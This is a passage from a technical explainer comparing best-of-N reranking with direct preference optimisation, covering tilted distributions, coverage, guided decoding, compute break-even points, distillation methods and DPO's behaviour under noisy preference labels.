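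In the caring example, ties reduce the divergence at N = 16 from 1.84 to 1.62. If the scorer also scored some wordings higher than others, but still ranked every helpful reply above every hedge and every hedge above every verdict, the three probabilities would stay the same and the divergence would be close to 1.84. The extra 0.22 nats would come from selecting among replies of the same kind, perhaps for length or a warmer tone, which can cause an off-target shift.

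### The order of scores and their size

Best-of-4 reranking and the ideal DPO solution at β = 1, which reweights the reference model's replies by exp(score/β), both help the user decide in 34% of cases. Best-of-4 hedges more often than the DPO solution (53% of cases against 38%) and gives a verdict less often (13% against 28%).

The difference arises because reranking uses only the order of the scores. Its factor N uᴺ⁻¹ can be written as N exp((N−1) log u), so best-of-N is also a tilt, but by the logarithm of a reply's rank. That logarithm rises steeply at the bottom of the ranking and much more slowly near the top. At N = 4, the factor is 125,000 times as large for a reply in the middle of the ranking as for one at the first percentile, but only eight times as large for the best reply as for the middle one. Reranking is therefore very good at removing poor replies but less good at picking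 the best of the decent ones.

Changing the scores without changing their order affects the tilt but not best-of-n. If helping scored 10 instead of 2, best-of-4 would send the same replies, but under the tilt at β = 1 the chatbot would help more than 99% of the time. If helping scored 1.01, barely above hedging, the chatbot would still help 81% of the time with best-of-16, but under the tilt it would help only 16% of the time and hedge 48%. A reranker can therefore make the chatbot act on a negligible preference most of the time, whereas DPO's ideal solution reflects the size of the preference, provided the labels capture it.

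Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that best-of-N equals the tilted distribution if and only if the density of scores rises exponentially up to a maximum. Equivalently, the score is a multiple of log u plus a constant, where u is the score's quantile. They also show that the per-token divergence between the two distributions shrinks to zero as replies get longer. This second proof assumes that each token depends on a limited stretch of preceding text, that the score is a sum of local scores, and that N grows exponentially with length. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token reply would need e¹⁰, or about 22,000, draws, so the result provides little information about best-of-16. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) also notes that best-of-N with a finite number of draws need not approximate the tilted distribution.

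### Why best-of-N is nearly optimal for win rate

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, argue that ignoring the size of scores barely hurts performance if the aim is to win comparisons, even though it discards information. Their argument is mathematical, so it doesn't depend on the older models they tested, but it relies on several assumptions.

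They assume that each reply has a true score, that a reply is preferred exactly when its true score is higher, and that the reranker has access to this score. They choose win rate against the reference model as the goal because comparisons show only which reply is better. Any change to the scores that keeps their order fits the same comparisons equally well, so an average score has no fixed meaning. They use KL divergence to measure how much else about the replies has changed. They also assume that scores are continuous and have no ties, as in the formulas above.

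A reply's chance of beating a random reply from the reference model is its rank u, so the win rate is the average rank. Maximising average rank at a given KL divergence is the same problem that DPO starts from, with rank in place of score. The solution is again a tilt, now proportional to exp(cu) for some constant c. At equal divergence, the gap in win rate between this optimum and best-of-N is largest at N = 2, where the optimum wins 67.6% of comparisons and best-of-2 wins 66.7%. At N = 16 the gap is about a hundredth of a percentage point.

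The caring example has ties, but it comes out much the same. All three distributions in this table have a divergence of 0.52 nats:

| Distribution | Helps | Hedges | Tells the user what to do | Average score | Win rate (strict judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 1.21 | 76.0% |
| Reference model tilted by rank | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 1.23 | 76.1% |
| Reference model tilted by score (β ≈ 0.76) | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 1.26 | 75.4% |

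Best-of-4 comes within about 0.1 points of the highest possible win rate. DPO's ideal solution has a slightly lower win rate but the highest possible average score. The differences between the two methods are small on both measures.

Whether win rate is the right standard depends on the chosen value. Win rate counts narrow and wide wins equally, which is reasonable for matters of taste. If one reply misleads a user about a medicine and another is only a little stiff, a developer has good reason to care about the size of the gap. Gui and colleagues accept that win rate is inappropriate where scores have an absolute scale. They also found that measured KL divergence can fail to reflect changes that any reader would notice, such as a large change in length, so a method can be optimal by this measure and still change more about the replies than the developer wanted.

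The strongest assumption is that the reranker knows the true score. This held by construction in their experiments, since an off-the-shelf reward model defined which replies were truly better. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, assume only that the reranker orders most pairs of ordinary replies correctly. They prove that best-of-N is still within a logarithmic factor of the best achievable win rate, provided that the developer tunes N. If N is too large, over-optimisation can void this guarantee. The guarantee also applies to win rate specifically. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the average true score instead and show that best-of-N can then fall short of the best possible method, even with the best choice of N.

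### Soft best-of-N

A developer who cares about the size of the scores can change how the software picks the winner. In soft best-of-N, introduced in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), the software still draws and scores N replies, but then picks among them at random, choosing reply i with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(y_i)/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{r(y_j)/\lambda}}$$

The temperature λ has the same role as β in DPO. As λ approaches zero, the method always picks the reply with the highest score, which is ordinary best-of-N. If λ is very large, the choice is nearly uniform and the user gets an ordinary reply from the reference model. For a fixed λ, the distribution of replies users receive approaches the tilted distribution with β = λ as N grows, and the KL divergence between the two falls in proportion to 1/N.

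With λ = 1, the target probabilities in the caring example are 0.34 for helping, 0.38 for hedging and 0.28 for a verdict. Soft best-of-4 gives 0.22, 0.40 and 0.38, and soft best-of-16 about 0.31, 0.39 and 0.30. The developer gets close to DPO's ideal solution without any training, and can change λ between messages.

Stronger tilts, which correspond to smaller values of λ, are harder for reranking to imitate. For scores between 0 and 1, the paper's general upper bound on the divergence from the target is sinh²(1/(2λ))/N, where N is the number of draws. At λ = 1, the bound is below 0.3 nats with a single draw, but at λ = 0.1 it takes about 5,500 draws to reach 1 nat. This is a worst-case bound, and many score distributions need fewer draws.

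Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) prove in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* that soft best-of-N never moves further from the reference model than its target does, so if N is too small, the replies change too little rather than too much. They also estimate this movement as log N minus the entropy of the selection probabilities, averaged over many sets of candidates. On average this estimate is never too low, and it exceeds the target's divergence by less than log 2, or 0.69 nats. A developer can therefore use the scores alone to estimate how far a reranker is moving the replies, without computing the probability of any text.

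Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, reach a similar target by making the number of draws random. Their method, Best-of-Poisson, draws one reply plus a Poisson-distributed number of others and sends the best. Averaging uᴺ⁻¹ over the random N turns the power of u into a function very close to an exponential. If the scores are spread evenly, so that score and rank coincide, the method's divergence from the reference model is within 0.007 nats of that of the tilted distribution with the same average score. A developer tunes only the average number of draws, instead of both N and λ.

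### What the reference model rarely writes

Every variant so far selects from replies that the reference model has written, so even a perfect scorer can't pick a desired reply that the model didn't produce. If each draw has probability p of being a desired reply, the probability that N draws include none is (1 − p)ᴺ. At p = 0.001, sixteen draws include a desired reply only about 1.6% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding one takes nearly 3,000 draws.

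Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure coverage by the expected number of draws needed to see an optimal reply. This is 1/p, where p is the chance that a single draw is optimal, averaged over prompts. Best-of-N misses the optimal reply at a rate no higher than this average divided by N. Difficult prompts dominate the average. If p is 0.1 on nine prompts in ten and 0.001 on the tenth, the average is 109 draws, although most prompts need only ten on average. Best-of-16 would then find the optimal reply 81% of the time on the easy prompts and hardly ever on the difficult ones. A developer who looked only at the overall success rate of 73% could miss that the chosen value is almost absent from replies to the difficult prompts. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) shows that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed.

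The developer could let the software keep drawing replies until one passes a threshold. With a threshold of 2 in the caring example, every user would get help with the decision, after ten draws on average. When p is 0.001, the average is a thousand draws. Beirami and colleagues find that this approach raises scores more effectively than best-of-N for a given amount of computing, while best-of-N gives a better win rate for a given divergence. The threshold must mean the same thing for every message, so rubric ratings suit this approach better than Bradley-Terry scores, which aren't comparable across messages.

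### When training can do better

Reranking can make a reply at most N times as likely as it was. The tilt in DPO's ideal solution has no such fixed limit. At β = 0.1, a two-point advantage multiplies the odds by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, which would turn a one-in-a-thousand reply into a near-certainty. But DPO can learn about this advantage only from pairs that contain such replies.

If the developer samples 10,000 pairs from the reference model, about 20 of the 20,000 replies will be of the desired kind. Training can apply what these few replies have in common to new messages, whereas a reranker must find a desired reply again for each message. The developer can also train on replies that the reference model would hardly ever write, taken from people or from a stronger model, as with the Olmo 3 pairs whose chosen replies came from Qwen3 32B. Training therefore most clearly has the advantage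 when the reference model rarely writes the desired kind of reply and the developer can get such replies elsewhere.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses how the source of the pairs affects DPO. With a fixed dataset, the error depends on the coverage of whichever model wrote the replies. In on-policy DPO, the developer samples pairs from the current model, has them labelled, trains on them and repeats this with the updated model. Each round makes the desired replies more common, so the next batch contains more information about them. On-policy DPO needs on the order of C log(1/ε) labelled pairs, where C is the coverage coefficient and ε is the target error. Any method that uses only pairs from the initial model needs on the order of C/ε² in the worst case. For ε = 0.1, that is about 2.3C against 100C, ignoring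 constant factors.

The analysis assumes a simplified model and judges who follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. In experiments on practical alignment tasks, on-policy DPO also did better than the offline version and improved steadily with each round. The first batch must still be large enough to contain some of the desired replies, so on-policy training reduces the coverage problem but doesn't remove it.

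Training can also suppress good replies that reranking would have found. Huang and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which the reference model gives the best reply at least one time in six, so sixteen draws would include it about 95% of the time. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, makes this reply extremely rare for a long period of training, even though the average score keeps rising. Penalising KL divergence from the original model doesn't prevent this, but repeatedly resetting the reference model to the latest version does. The proof concerns reinforcement learning and doesn't carry over to DPO on fixed pairs.

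### How reranking differs from guided decoding

The software can intervene while the model is writing instead of waiting for complete replies. In principle, it could reproduce the tilted distribution exactly, one token at a time. But Khalaf and colleagues explain that the correct probability of the next token depends on the scores of every possible continuation, and there are too many to add up. Guided decoding uses an estimate instead.

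*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), an early example, uses a prefix scorer, which is a model that estimates from an unfinished reply how good the finished one is likely to be. In the token-by-token version, the software uses the scorer at every token to make unpromising continuations less likely. In the blockwise version, the chatbot writes K short continuations, the software keeps the most promising one, and the chatbot continues from there. If one block covers the whole reply, this is ordinary reranking. Among more recent refinements, *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) generates more candidates for the parts of a reply that matter most.

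Reranking a few candidates has much more effect when it is repeated throughout a reply than when it is done once, on complete replies. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the two methods on 1,024 prompts, using several reward models and recording the worst of their scores. With replies of up to 256 tokens, choosing among four candidates every 16 tokens gave a higher worst-case score than choosing among 16 complete replies. A 256-token reply has 16 blocks, and each choice can make a block up to four times as likely, so the whole reply can become up to 4¹⁶, or about 4 billion, times as likely. Choosing once among 16 complete replies can make a reply at most 16 times as likely.

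Guided decoding's greater reach also lets it depart much further from the reference model. The KL formula limits each choice among four to 0.64 nats, so sixteen choices can add up to about 10 nats, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16. Guided decoding also requires scoring unfinished text, which is harder than scoring a complete reply. A reply to the user with the ailing parent might set out the options fairly for three paragraphs and then end with "so you should quit". A reranker chooses after scoring the whole reply, including that sentence, but a prefix scorer has to predict the sentence or steer the model away from it when most of the reply is fixed.

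## What each method needs in data, computing and access

DPO needs most of its resources before release, when the developer collects preference pairs and runs the training. Reranking can need almost no setup if a suitable scorer already exists, but the system must then generate and score N replies for every message. Which method uses fewer resources overall therefore depends heavily on how many messages the chatbot will answer. A developer who can't obtain the model's weights may have to use reranking, because DPO changes those weights.

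### Pairs, scorers and labels

DPO can learn a chosen value only from pairs whose two replies differ on it. If a developer draws both replies from the reference model in the caring example, 46% of the pairs contain two replies of the same kind, usually two verdicts. The labels on those pairs record some other preference, perhaps for a warmer tone. Only 18% of the pairs contain one reply that helps the user decide and one that doesn't. Drawing four replies per prompt and pairing the best with the worst cuts the share of same-kind pairs to 14%, but it doubles the number of replies to generate and requires a way to rank them.

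Reranking needs a scorer. If the scorer is a reward model, its developer can train it on the same pairs that DPO would use, so labelling costs about the same. The Tulu 3 developers trained a reward model and a DPO model on one preference dataset. In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) used that 8-billion-parameter reward model to score responses from the model that had not yet gone through DPO. Shi and colleagues showed in theory that a reward model may need fewer pairs than DPO when the judges' standard is simple.

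A language model with a rubric needs no new pairs. The developer still needs some labelled replies to check that the rubric produces the intended ratings, and perhaps to tune a setting or two. In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2025) found that about ten prompts from a development set were enough to tune their reranker's one setting so that it beat ordinary best-of-N.

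Reranking needs the least data when an existing model can reliably apply the chosen value from a written description. If people recognise the desired conduct but can't describe it well, as may happen with tact, the developer needs human comparisons for either method. A good rubric also helps DPO, because a model can use it to label pairs offline. DPO needs those ratings only once, whereas a reranker has to rate replies to every message. Rating four replies for each of 271,000 pairs takes about 1.1 million ratings. A best-of-16 reranker reaches that number after about 68,000 messages, and each further message adds 16 ratings.

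### A break-even calculation

Faria and Smith estimate that DPO training of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on about 271,000 pairs took roughly 1.75 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. To compare this with reranking, we can assume that a model uses 2 operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, that replies are 500 tokens long, and that the scorer also has 8 billion parameters. Writing one reply takes 2 × 8 billion × 500 = 8 × 10¹² operations, and scoring it takes the same number.

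Best-of-16 adds 15 replies and 16 scores per message, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ operations. At that rate, the added computing equals the computing used for training after about 70,000 messages. Best-of-4 adds three replies and four scores per message, so it reaches this break-even point after about 310,000 messages.

These figures treat the scorer as free. Training a model takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, 2 to run it forwards and 4 to work out how to adjust the weights. DPO adds another 2 for the frozen copy. A reward model of the same size, trained on the same pairs, would therefore cost about three quarters as much as DPO, or 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. A developer who has to train one saves little by avoiding DPO, and the break-even point falls by a factor of four:

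| N | Extra operations per reply | Break-even with a ready-made scorer | Break-even if the scorer must be trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 310,000 replies | 78,000 replies |
| 16 | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | 70,000 replies | 18,000 replies |
| 64 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 17,000 replies | 4,300 replies |

Model size and reply length hardly matter to the result, because they multiply the cost on both sides. For n pairs, one pass through the data, a scorer as large as the chatbot and replies of the same length in training and use, the break-even number of replies with a ready-made scorer is about

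$$M\approx\frac{8n}{2N-1}$$

A dataset for a single value can be far smaller than Tulu 3's. With 4,000 pairs, DPO would need less total computing than best-of-16 after about 1,000 replies. An internal tool might take months to produce that many replies, while a popular chatbot would produce them within minutes.

Several omitted factors could change the break-even point substantially. The most obvious is labelling, since human comparisons can cost more than the training run. Training five models to find a good β multiplies both DPO's computation and the break-even point by five. Long conversations lower the break-even point, because the scorer has to process the conversation as well as the reply. A conversation of 10,000 tokens adds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations. The break-even point for best-of-16 then falls to about 43,000, even if the scorer processes the conversation only once and reuses its internal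 results for all 16 candidates. If it starts afresh for each candidate, the break-even point is about 6,000.

Counting operations also leaves out waiting time. A chatbot normally displays its reply as it writes, but a reranker can't show the first word until all the candidates are finished and scored. Generating the candidates in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* that best-of-N still divides the number of users the same hardware can serve by N.

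N, the number of draws per reply, matters most. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) cites older research suggesting that best-of-N might need as many as 10,000 draws to compete with training. At that N, DPO would need less computing in total than reranking after about 110 replies. If 4 or 16 draws are enough for the chosen value, reranking is a realistic option for a service with modest traffic.

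### Weights or text alone

To run DPO, a developer must be able to compute the probability of a given reply and change the model's weights. Companies that sell access to a model through an API, an interface that takes messages and returns text, often allow neither. Faria and Smith note that private weights rule out fine-tuning, although the company could offer to run the training itself.

Reranking needs only the text of the replies, so it works with a model that the developer can't inspect, as Jinnai and colleagues emphasise. The developer can also keep the scorer private. For example, a hospital could rerank a commercial chatbot's replies with a scorer it trained on confidential cases, without sharing that scorer with the provider.

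Text access is enough for more than picking the best of N. Faria and Smith's method, QAlign, approaches the tilted distribution that is also DPO's ideal solution. The software starts with an ordinary reply, picks a random position in it and asks the model to rewrite everything from there on. It then replaces the old reply with the new one with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_{\text{new}})-r(y_{\text{old}})}{\beta}\right)\frac{|y_{\text{old}}|}{|y_{\text{new}}|}\right\}$$

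where |y| is the reply's length in tokens. At β = 1 and equal lengths, the software always accepts a change from a verdict to helping, and accepts the reverse change 14% of the time. After many steps, replies turn up about as often as they would under the tilt. The software never needs to know their probabilities, which cancel out of the formula.

Each rewrite covers half a reply on average, so QAlign generates about half as many tokens as drawing the same number of independent replies. But its steps must run one after another, which makes the wait longer. Faria and Smith say QAlign could work through an API, but they tested it only on models with downloadable weights. The API would also have to let the software supply the beginning of a reply for the model to continue.

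### Revising the values, keeping records and releasing weights

Developers will need to revise the chosen values at some point, if only to correct a mistake in the first rubric. With DPO, they must relabel or rebuild the affected pairs and train the chatbot again. Jinnai and colleagues say best-of-N has the advantage that only the scorer needs updating. How much work this saves depends on the scorer. Editing a rubric takes minutes, but retraining a reward model as large as the chatbot takes nearly as much computing as DPO.

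Changing the weight of one value is easier still. In the earlier example of four averaged ratings, a reply rated 2 for honesty beat one rated 5. If honesty counts double, the first reply averages 3.8 and the second 4.2, so the second wins. A reranker can apply the new weight to the next message. In a DPO dataset, the same change would reverse which reply is preferred in some pairs, and the chatbot would behave as before until the developer retrained it.

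With reranking, a developer can also log all the candidates, their scores and which one was sent. In the caring example, the developer would see that the underlying chatbot still gives verdicts 60% of the time, and which messages produced no helpful candidate. The developer could also apply a proposed weight to the logged candidates to see which past replies would have changed, without generating anything new. Such a log takes up to N times the storage, may contain harmful text that no user ever saw, and doesn't show why a reward model gave a particular score.

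A DPO model writes only one reply, so it leaves no equivalent record. Raman and colleagues describe training's changes to a model as potentially unintended and opaque, whereas methods like best-of-N leave the weights unchanged. A developer who keeps the frozen reference model can still compare it with the DPO model on the same prompts, but has to design that comparison separately.

DPO has the advantage when the developer publishes the weights. Anyone who downloads a DPO model gets the trained behaviour with it, at least until they fine-tune the model further. A developer who plans to release weights can't rely on reranking alone, because people who download the model get only the reference model. Unless they also install the scorer and the selection software and generate the extra draws, 60% of replies to the caring question are verdicts again. The same happens if a company's own engineers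 switch the reranker off to save money during a busy period.

### Spending draws where they help

Drawing the same number of replies, N, for every message wastes computing on easy ones. Raman and colleagues illustrate this with a total of 50 draws and two prompts, one on which 95% of replies succeed and one on which 5% do. With 25 draws each, an average of 1.72 prompts get at least one successful reply, and nearly all of the shortfall comes from the hard prompt. If the software first draws ten replies for each and then uses the remaining 30 on a prompt that still lacks a success, the average rises to 1.87.

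Their method, AdaBoN, extends this idea to scores that vary continuously. It first uses part of the budget to generate the same number of replies to every prompt in a batch. It uses each prompt's scores to estimate the distribution of scores for further replies, and hence how much each further reply would be expected to raise the best score. It then assigns the remaining replies one at a time, always to the prompt with the largest expected gain. Because the expected gain shrinks with each further reply to a prompt, this rule would be optimal if the estimates were exact.

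Bradley-Terry scores aren't comparable across prompts, but adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change the gain from sampling another response. However, the rule assumes that a one-point improvement is equally valuable on every prompt. A developer who cares more about medical questions than about recipes would have to give more weight to gains on the medical ones.

Raman and colleagues tested AdaBoN with 12 combinations of chatbot and scorer on 50 batches of five prompts. They used an average of 120 draws per prompt, three quarters of them in the first stage. AdaBoN beat a uniform allocation on 76% to 100% of the batches, depending on the combination, as measured by the total of the best scores in a batch. Its median win rate ranged from 54% to 62%. It was competitive with uniform allocations that had budgets about 20% larger, and it generally did better with more prompts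 in a batch.

That saving is modest and wouldn't move the break-even point by much. AdaBoN is hard to use in a chatbot mainly because it needs several prompts at once. A busy service could pool messages from different users, but a model running on one person's phone usually has only one message to answer. The two-stage design keeps the delay down because the software can draw all the replies within a stage in parallel. Estimating the distributions and allocating the draws took under a tenth of a second on average in the combination that Raman and colleagues timed.

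### Distilling best-of-N into the weights

A developer who has the weights can use distillation, which trains the chatbot to write in one attempt the kind of reply that best-of-N would have selected. This removes almost all of the extra computing that best-of-N needs for each reply. The experiments below use models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-2, so their scores are weak evidence about current chatbots, but the training methods don't depend on those models.

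A model fine-tuned on the best of N replies to each of many prompts should, in theory, match the best-of-N distribution. But Gui and colleagues found only a marginal improvement over the reference model, and Amini and colleagues also got poor results.

Gui and colleagues' method, BoNBoN, trains on the best and the worst of N replies. It exploits the fact that the best-of-N distribution has a known formula. Averaged over such pairs, best-of-N raises the logarithm of the ratio between the best reply's probability and the worst reply's by

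$$(N-1)\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac1k$$

For N = 8, this is about 18.1 nats. One part of the loss penalises margins above or below that target, so the margin has a definite size and the developer doesn't have to choose β. The other part trains the model to imitate the best reply, which guards against likelihood displacement.

In tests with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, BoNBoN came closer to best-of-8 than DPO did. DPO models with comparable win rates changed the replies much more, in some cases nearly doubling their average length. Because a reward model defined which replies were better, these results don't show whether people would agree.

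Amini and colleagues' variational best-of-N uses reinforcement learning instead. The reward for a reply depends on the logarithm of its rank among the reference model's replies. To estimate ranks, the software draws and scores a set of replies to each prompt before training. N appears only in the reward formula, so raising it from 10 to 100 requires no more draws. On their small movie-review task, Amini and colleagues got competitive results from 32 replies per prompt, and this preparation took ten minutes on one graphics processor.

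The aim of that task was to make the reviews positive. Best-of-N itself gave the best results, and variational best-of-N came closest to it. When Amini and colleagues pooled the trained models and kept those with the best trade-offs between win rate and KL divergence, 50% came from variational best-of-N, 42% from DPO, and 4% each from PPO and BoNBoN. When they used average score instead of win rate, DPO's share fell to 10% and PPO's rose to 33%.

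They then trained a Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, setting N to 100 and judging the summaries with a separate, larger reward model. Best-of-100 again performed best, and variational best-of-N came closest to it overall among the trained models. DPO and BoNBoN were competitive only at low sampling temperatures, which favour the most probable tokens. BoNBoN therefore did much worse here than in its inventors' tests. Each team reported that its own method came closest to best-of-N, and neither result settles which a developer should use. Both teams found that distilling best-of-N into a model loses some of its performance.

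A third method keeps N small at every step. If a model has learned to imitate best-of-2, drawing two replies from it and keeping the better one is equivalent to best-of-4 from the original model. Four rounds of perfect imitation would reproduce best-of-16. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, turns this into a continuous procedure. For each prompt, the software draws one reply from the model in training and two from an anchor, a running average of that model's recent versions. It trains the model to imitate the better anchor reply and penalises the model's own reply if it scores below both.

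Google DeepMind used this procedure for several openly released models, including Gemma 1.1. On a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, the procedure reached higher scores at the same KL divergence than a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm did at any of four penalty strengths. Each further round of training raises the effective N, so the developer has to decide when to stop instead of choosing N in advance. Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an N eventually leads to over-optimisation.

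Distillation changes what the developer needs as well as how much computing each reply takes. It requires the weights and a scorer, so a developer with only API access can't use it. A new rubric has no effect until the next training run, and the trained model produces no rejected candidates to log. But if the developer releases the weights, the behaviour is included.

### Using a reranker to make DPO's training pairs

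Some DPO pipelines, such as Tulu 3's, also use reranking to build their training data, with a scorer picking the chosen reply from several candidates. Jinnai and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, generating 128 replies to each prompt and using the lowest-scoring one as the rejected reply. For the 9,690 prompts of AlpacaFarm, a collection of everyday instructions, that comes to about 1.24 million replies. A live best-of-16 reranker would generate as many in answering about 77,500 messages.

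The wider selection improved the trained chatbots' scores from a second reward model, Eurus. On AlpacaFarm, the chatbot trained on best-and-worst pairs scored more than 1,300, compared with 1,140 for the one trained on pairs of random draws. Scores also improved on separate sets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness.

Choosing N for this purpose is different from choosing it for live replies, because a dataset needs informative comparisons as well as good winners. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a reward model learns from such pairs. Their cleanest case pairs the best of N replies with a fresh, independent draw. With unlimited data, the learned score of a reply is then, up to a constant,

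$$\log\frac{\pi^{(N)}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This score is the logarithm of the factor by which best-of-N multiplies the reply's probability. The learned scores put the replies in the right order, but the gaps between them depend on N. In the caring example, the judges' scores put helping one point above hedging and hedging one point above a verdict. In the learned scores, those gaps are 0.7 and 2.1 points for N = 4, and 2.6 and 7.2 points for N = 16.

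Putting this score into DPO's ideal solution with β = 1 gives exactly the best-of-N distribution, so training on such pairs is another way to distil it. A smaller β moves the ideal model further towards the preferred responses. With best-of-4 pairs and β = 0.1, it would help the user decide more than 99% of the time, compared with 34% for best-of-4 itself. The developer has then applied the same preference twice, in selecting the pairs and in choosing a small β.

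In practice, pipelines usually take the rejected reply from the same N candidates as the preferred one. The better reply then wins every comparison, so the loss puts no upper limit on the gaps. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, if the scores have a fixed bound, the result still approaches the independent case as N grows.

A larger N makes each comparison clearer but leaves fewer kinds of comparison in the data. With an independent rejected reply, 32% of draws in the caring example pair a chosen hedge with a rejected verdict when N = 4. The share falls to 11% at N = 16 and below 0.1% at N = 64. A model trained on the N = 64 data would learn almost nothing directly about whether the hedge or the verdict is better, though it may face that choice on a difficult message. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a larger N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating replies is the main constraint,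 and their experiments on artificial and real preference data support this.

When pairs are made this way, the scorer's mistakes carry over into DPO's training labels. The scorer that Jinnai and colleagues used for their pairs had a rank correlation of only 0.40 with Eurus on AlpacaFarm. The highest-scoring of 128 replies may be there partly because the scorer overrated it, and the lowest-scoring partly because the scorer underrated it. If the scorer overrates long replies, for example, the chosen replies will tend to be longer than the rejected ones across the dataset, and DPO will train the chatbot to write longer replies as well as to follow the chosen value.

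Jinnai and colleagues reduced this problem by changing how the reranker picks the winner. Their version adds to each candidate's score a bonus for its average similarity in meaning to the other candidates:

$$r(x,y)+\beta\,\frac1N\sum_{y'}U(y,y')$$

Here U is the similarity between two replies, and β sets the size of the bonus rather than the strength of DPO's penalty. With the bonus, an unusual reply needs a larger lead in score to win. DPO models trained on these winners scored higher on Eurus, a reward model, than models trained on the ordinary best-of-128 winners. Both sets of pairs came from the same scorer, so the improvement came from relying less on its top choice. Jinnai and colleagues acknowledge that a human evaluation would be desirable.

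If the developer later corrects the scorer, a live reranker applies the correction to the next message, but a chatbot trained on the old scorer's pairs keeps the mistake in its weights, so the developer has to find the affected pairs, rescore them and train again. If the developer saved only the winners and losers, they may also have to generate the candidates again.

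## How direct preference optimisation fails when preference data are flawed

Preference data can be flawed in several ways, which affect DPO differently. Labellers sometimes click the wrong reply by accident. They may also share a habit, such as favouring longer replies, or disagree about what makes a reply good. Even when every label is right, the pairs may leave out the replies that the chatbot usually writes, or compare two replies that barely differ. Collecting more data of the same sort reduces the effect of accidental errors but does little about the other problems.

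### Random label errors

Suppose 90% of judges truly prefer reply A to reply B, and labellers accidentally reverse 20% of the labels. The share of labels favouring A is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. DPO's loss is lowest when the margin between the two implicit rewards equals the log-odds of the recorded labels, so the fitted margin falls from log(0.90/0.10) ≈ 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26) ≈ 1.05. A still ranks above B, but at β = 1 the ideal solution multiplies the odds of A against B by 2.8 instead of 9.

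The margin stops at 1.05 because DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks in the opposite order to their label. At a margin of 2.20, each label favouring A has a weight of 0.1 and each label favouring B has a weight of 0.9, so the labels favouring B, whether mistaken or sincere, pull the margin back down even though they are only 26% of the total.

With a flip rate of ε, a true share p becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)p. At ε = 0.2, this compresses strong preferences more than weak ones:

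| True share preferring A | Recorded share | True log-odds | Fitted log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 73% | 64% | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

A developer can't fully compensate by lowering β, because a value that pushes the model the right amount on the 90% pair pushes it too much on the 60% pair and too little on the 99% pair.

These figures assume unlimited labels. With only five labels on the 90% pair, the majority favours the wrong reply about 11% of the time, compared with less than 1% without the flips. More labels reduce this risk, provided errors are equally likely everywhere. If labellers are wrong 60% of the time on medical questions and rarely elsewhere, the overall error rate may look modest even though DPO teaches the model the reverse of the chosen value on those questions.

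*ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found 20% to 40% of preference labels to be incorrect or ambiguous, whether people or language models supplied them. It also cites a 30% drop in DPO's win rate when the noise rate rose by 10%. *RE-PO* lists inconsistent instructions, uneven expertise and careless or hostile feedback among the causes of flawed labels, and not all of these produce random errors. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li analyse training runs that stop after a limited number of steps, as real ones do. They find that the damage depends on the type of noise, the number of samples and the distribution of the preference data, as well as on the error rate.

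### Label smoothing

Conservative DPO treats every label as if it had a probability ε of being wrong. For a margin m between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected replies, its loss is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

The weight on a pair changes from σ(−m) to σ(−m) − ε. It is zero at m = log((1−ε)/ε) and negative above that, so training narrows any margin wider than this target. At ε = 0.2, the target is 1.39. Ordinary DPO has no such target for a pair with a single label and keeps widening the margin as long as training continues.

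Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024), in *Would I Lie To You?*, used this loss mainly to keep a 551-million-parameter model close to its starting point. They set ε = 0.25 and β = 0.6, which makes the target a roughly sixfold increase in the ratio of the chosen reply's probability to the rejected one's.

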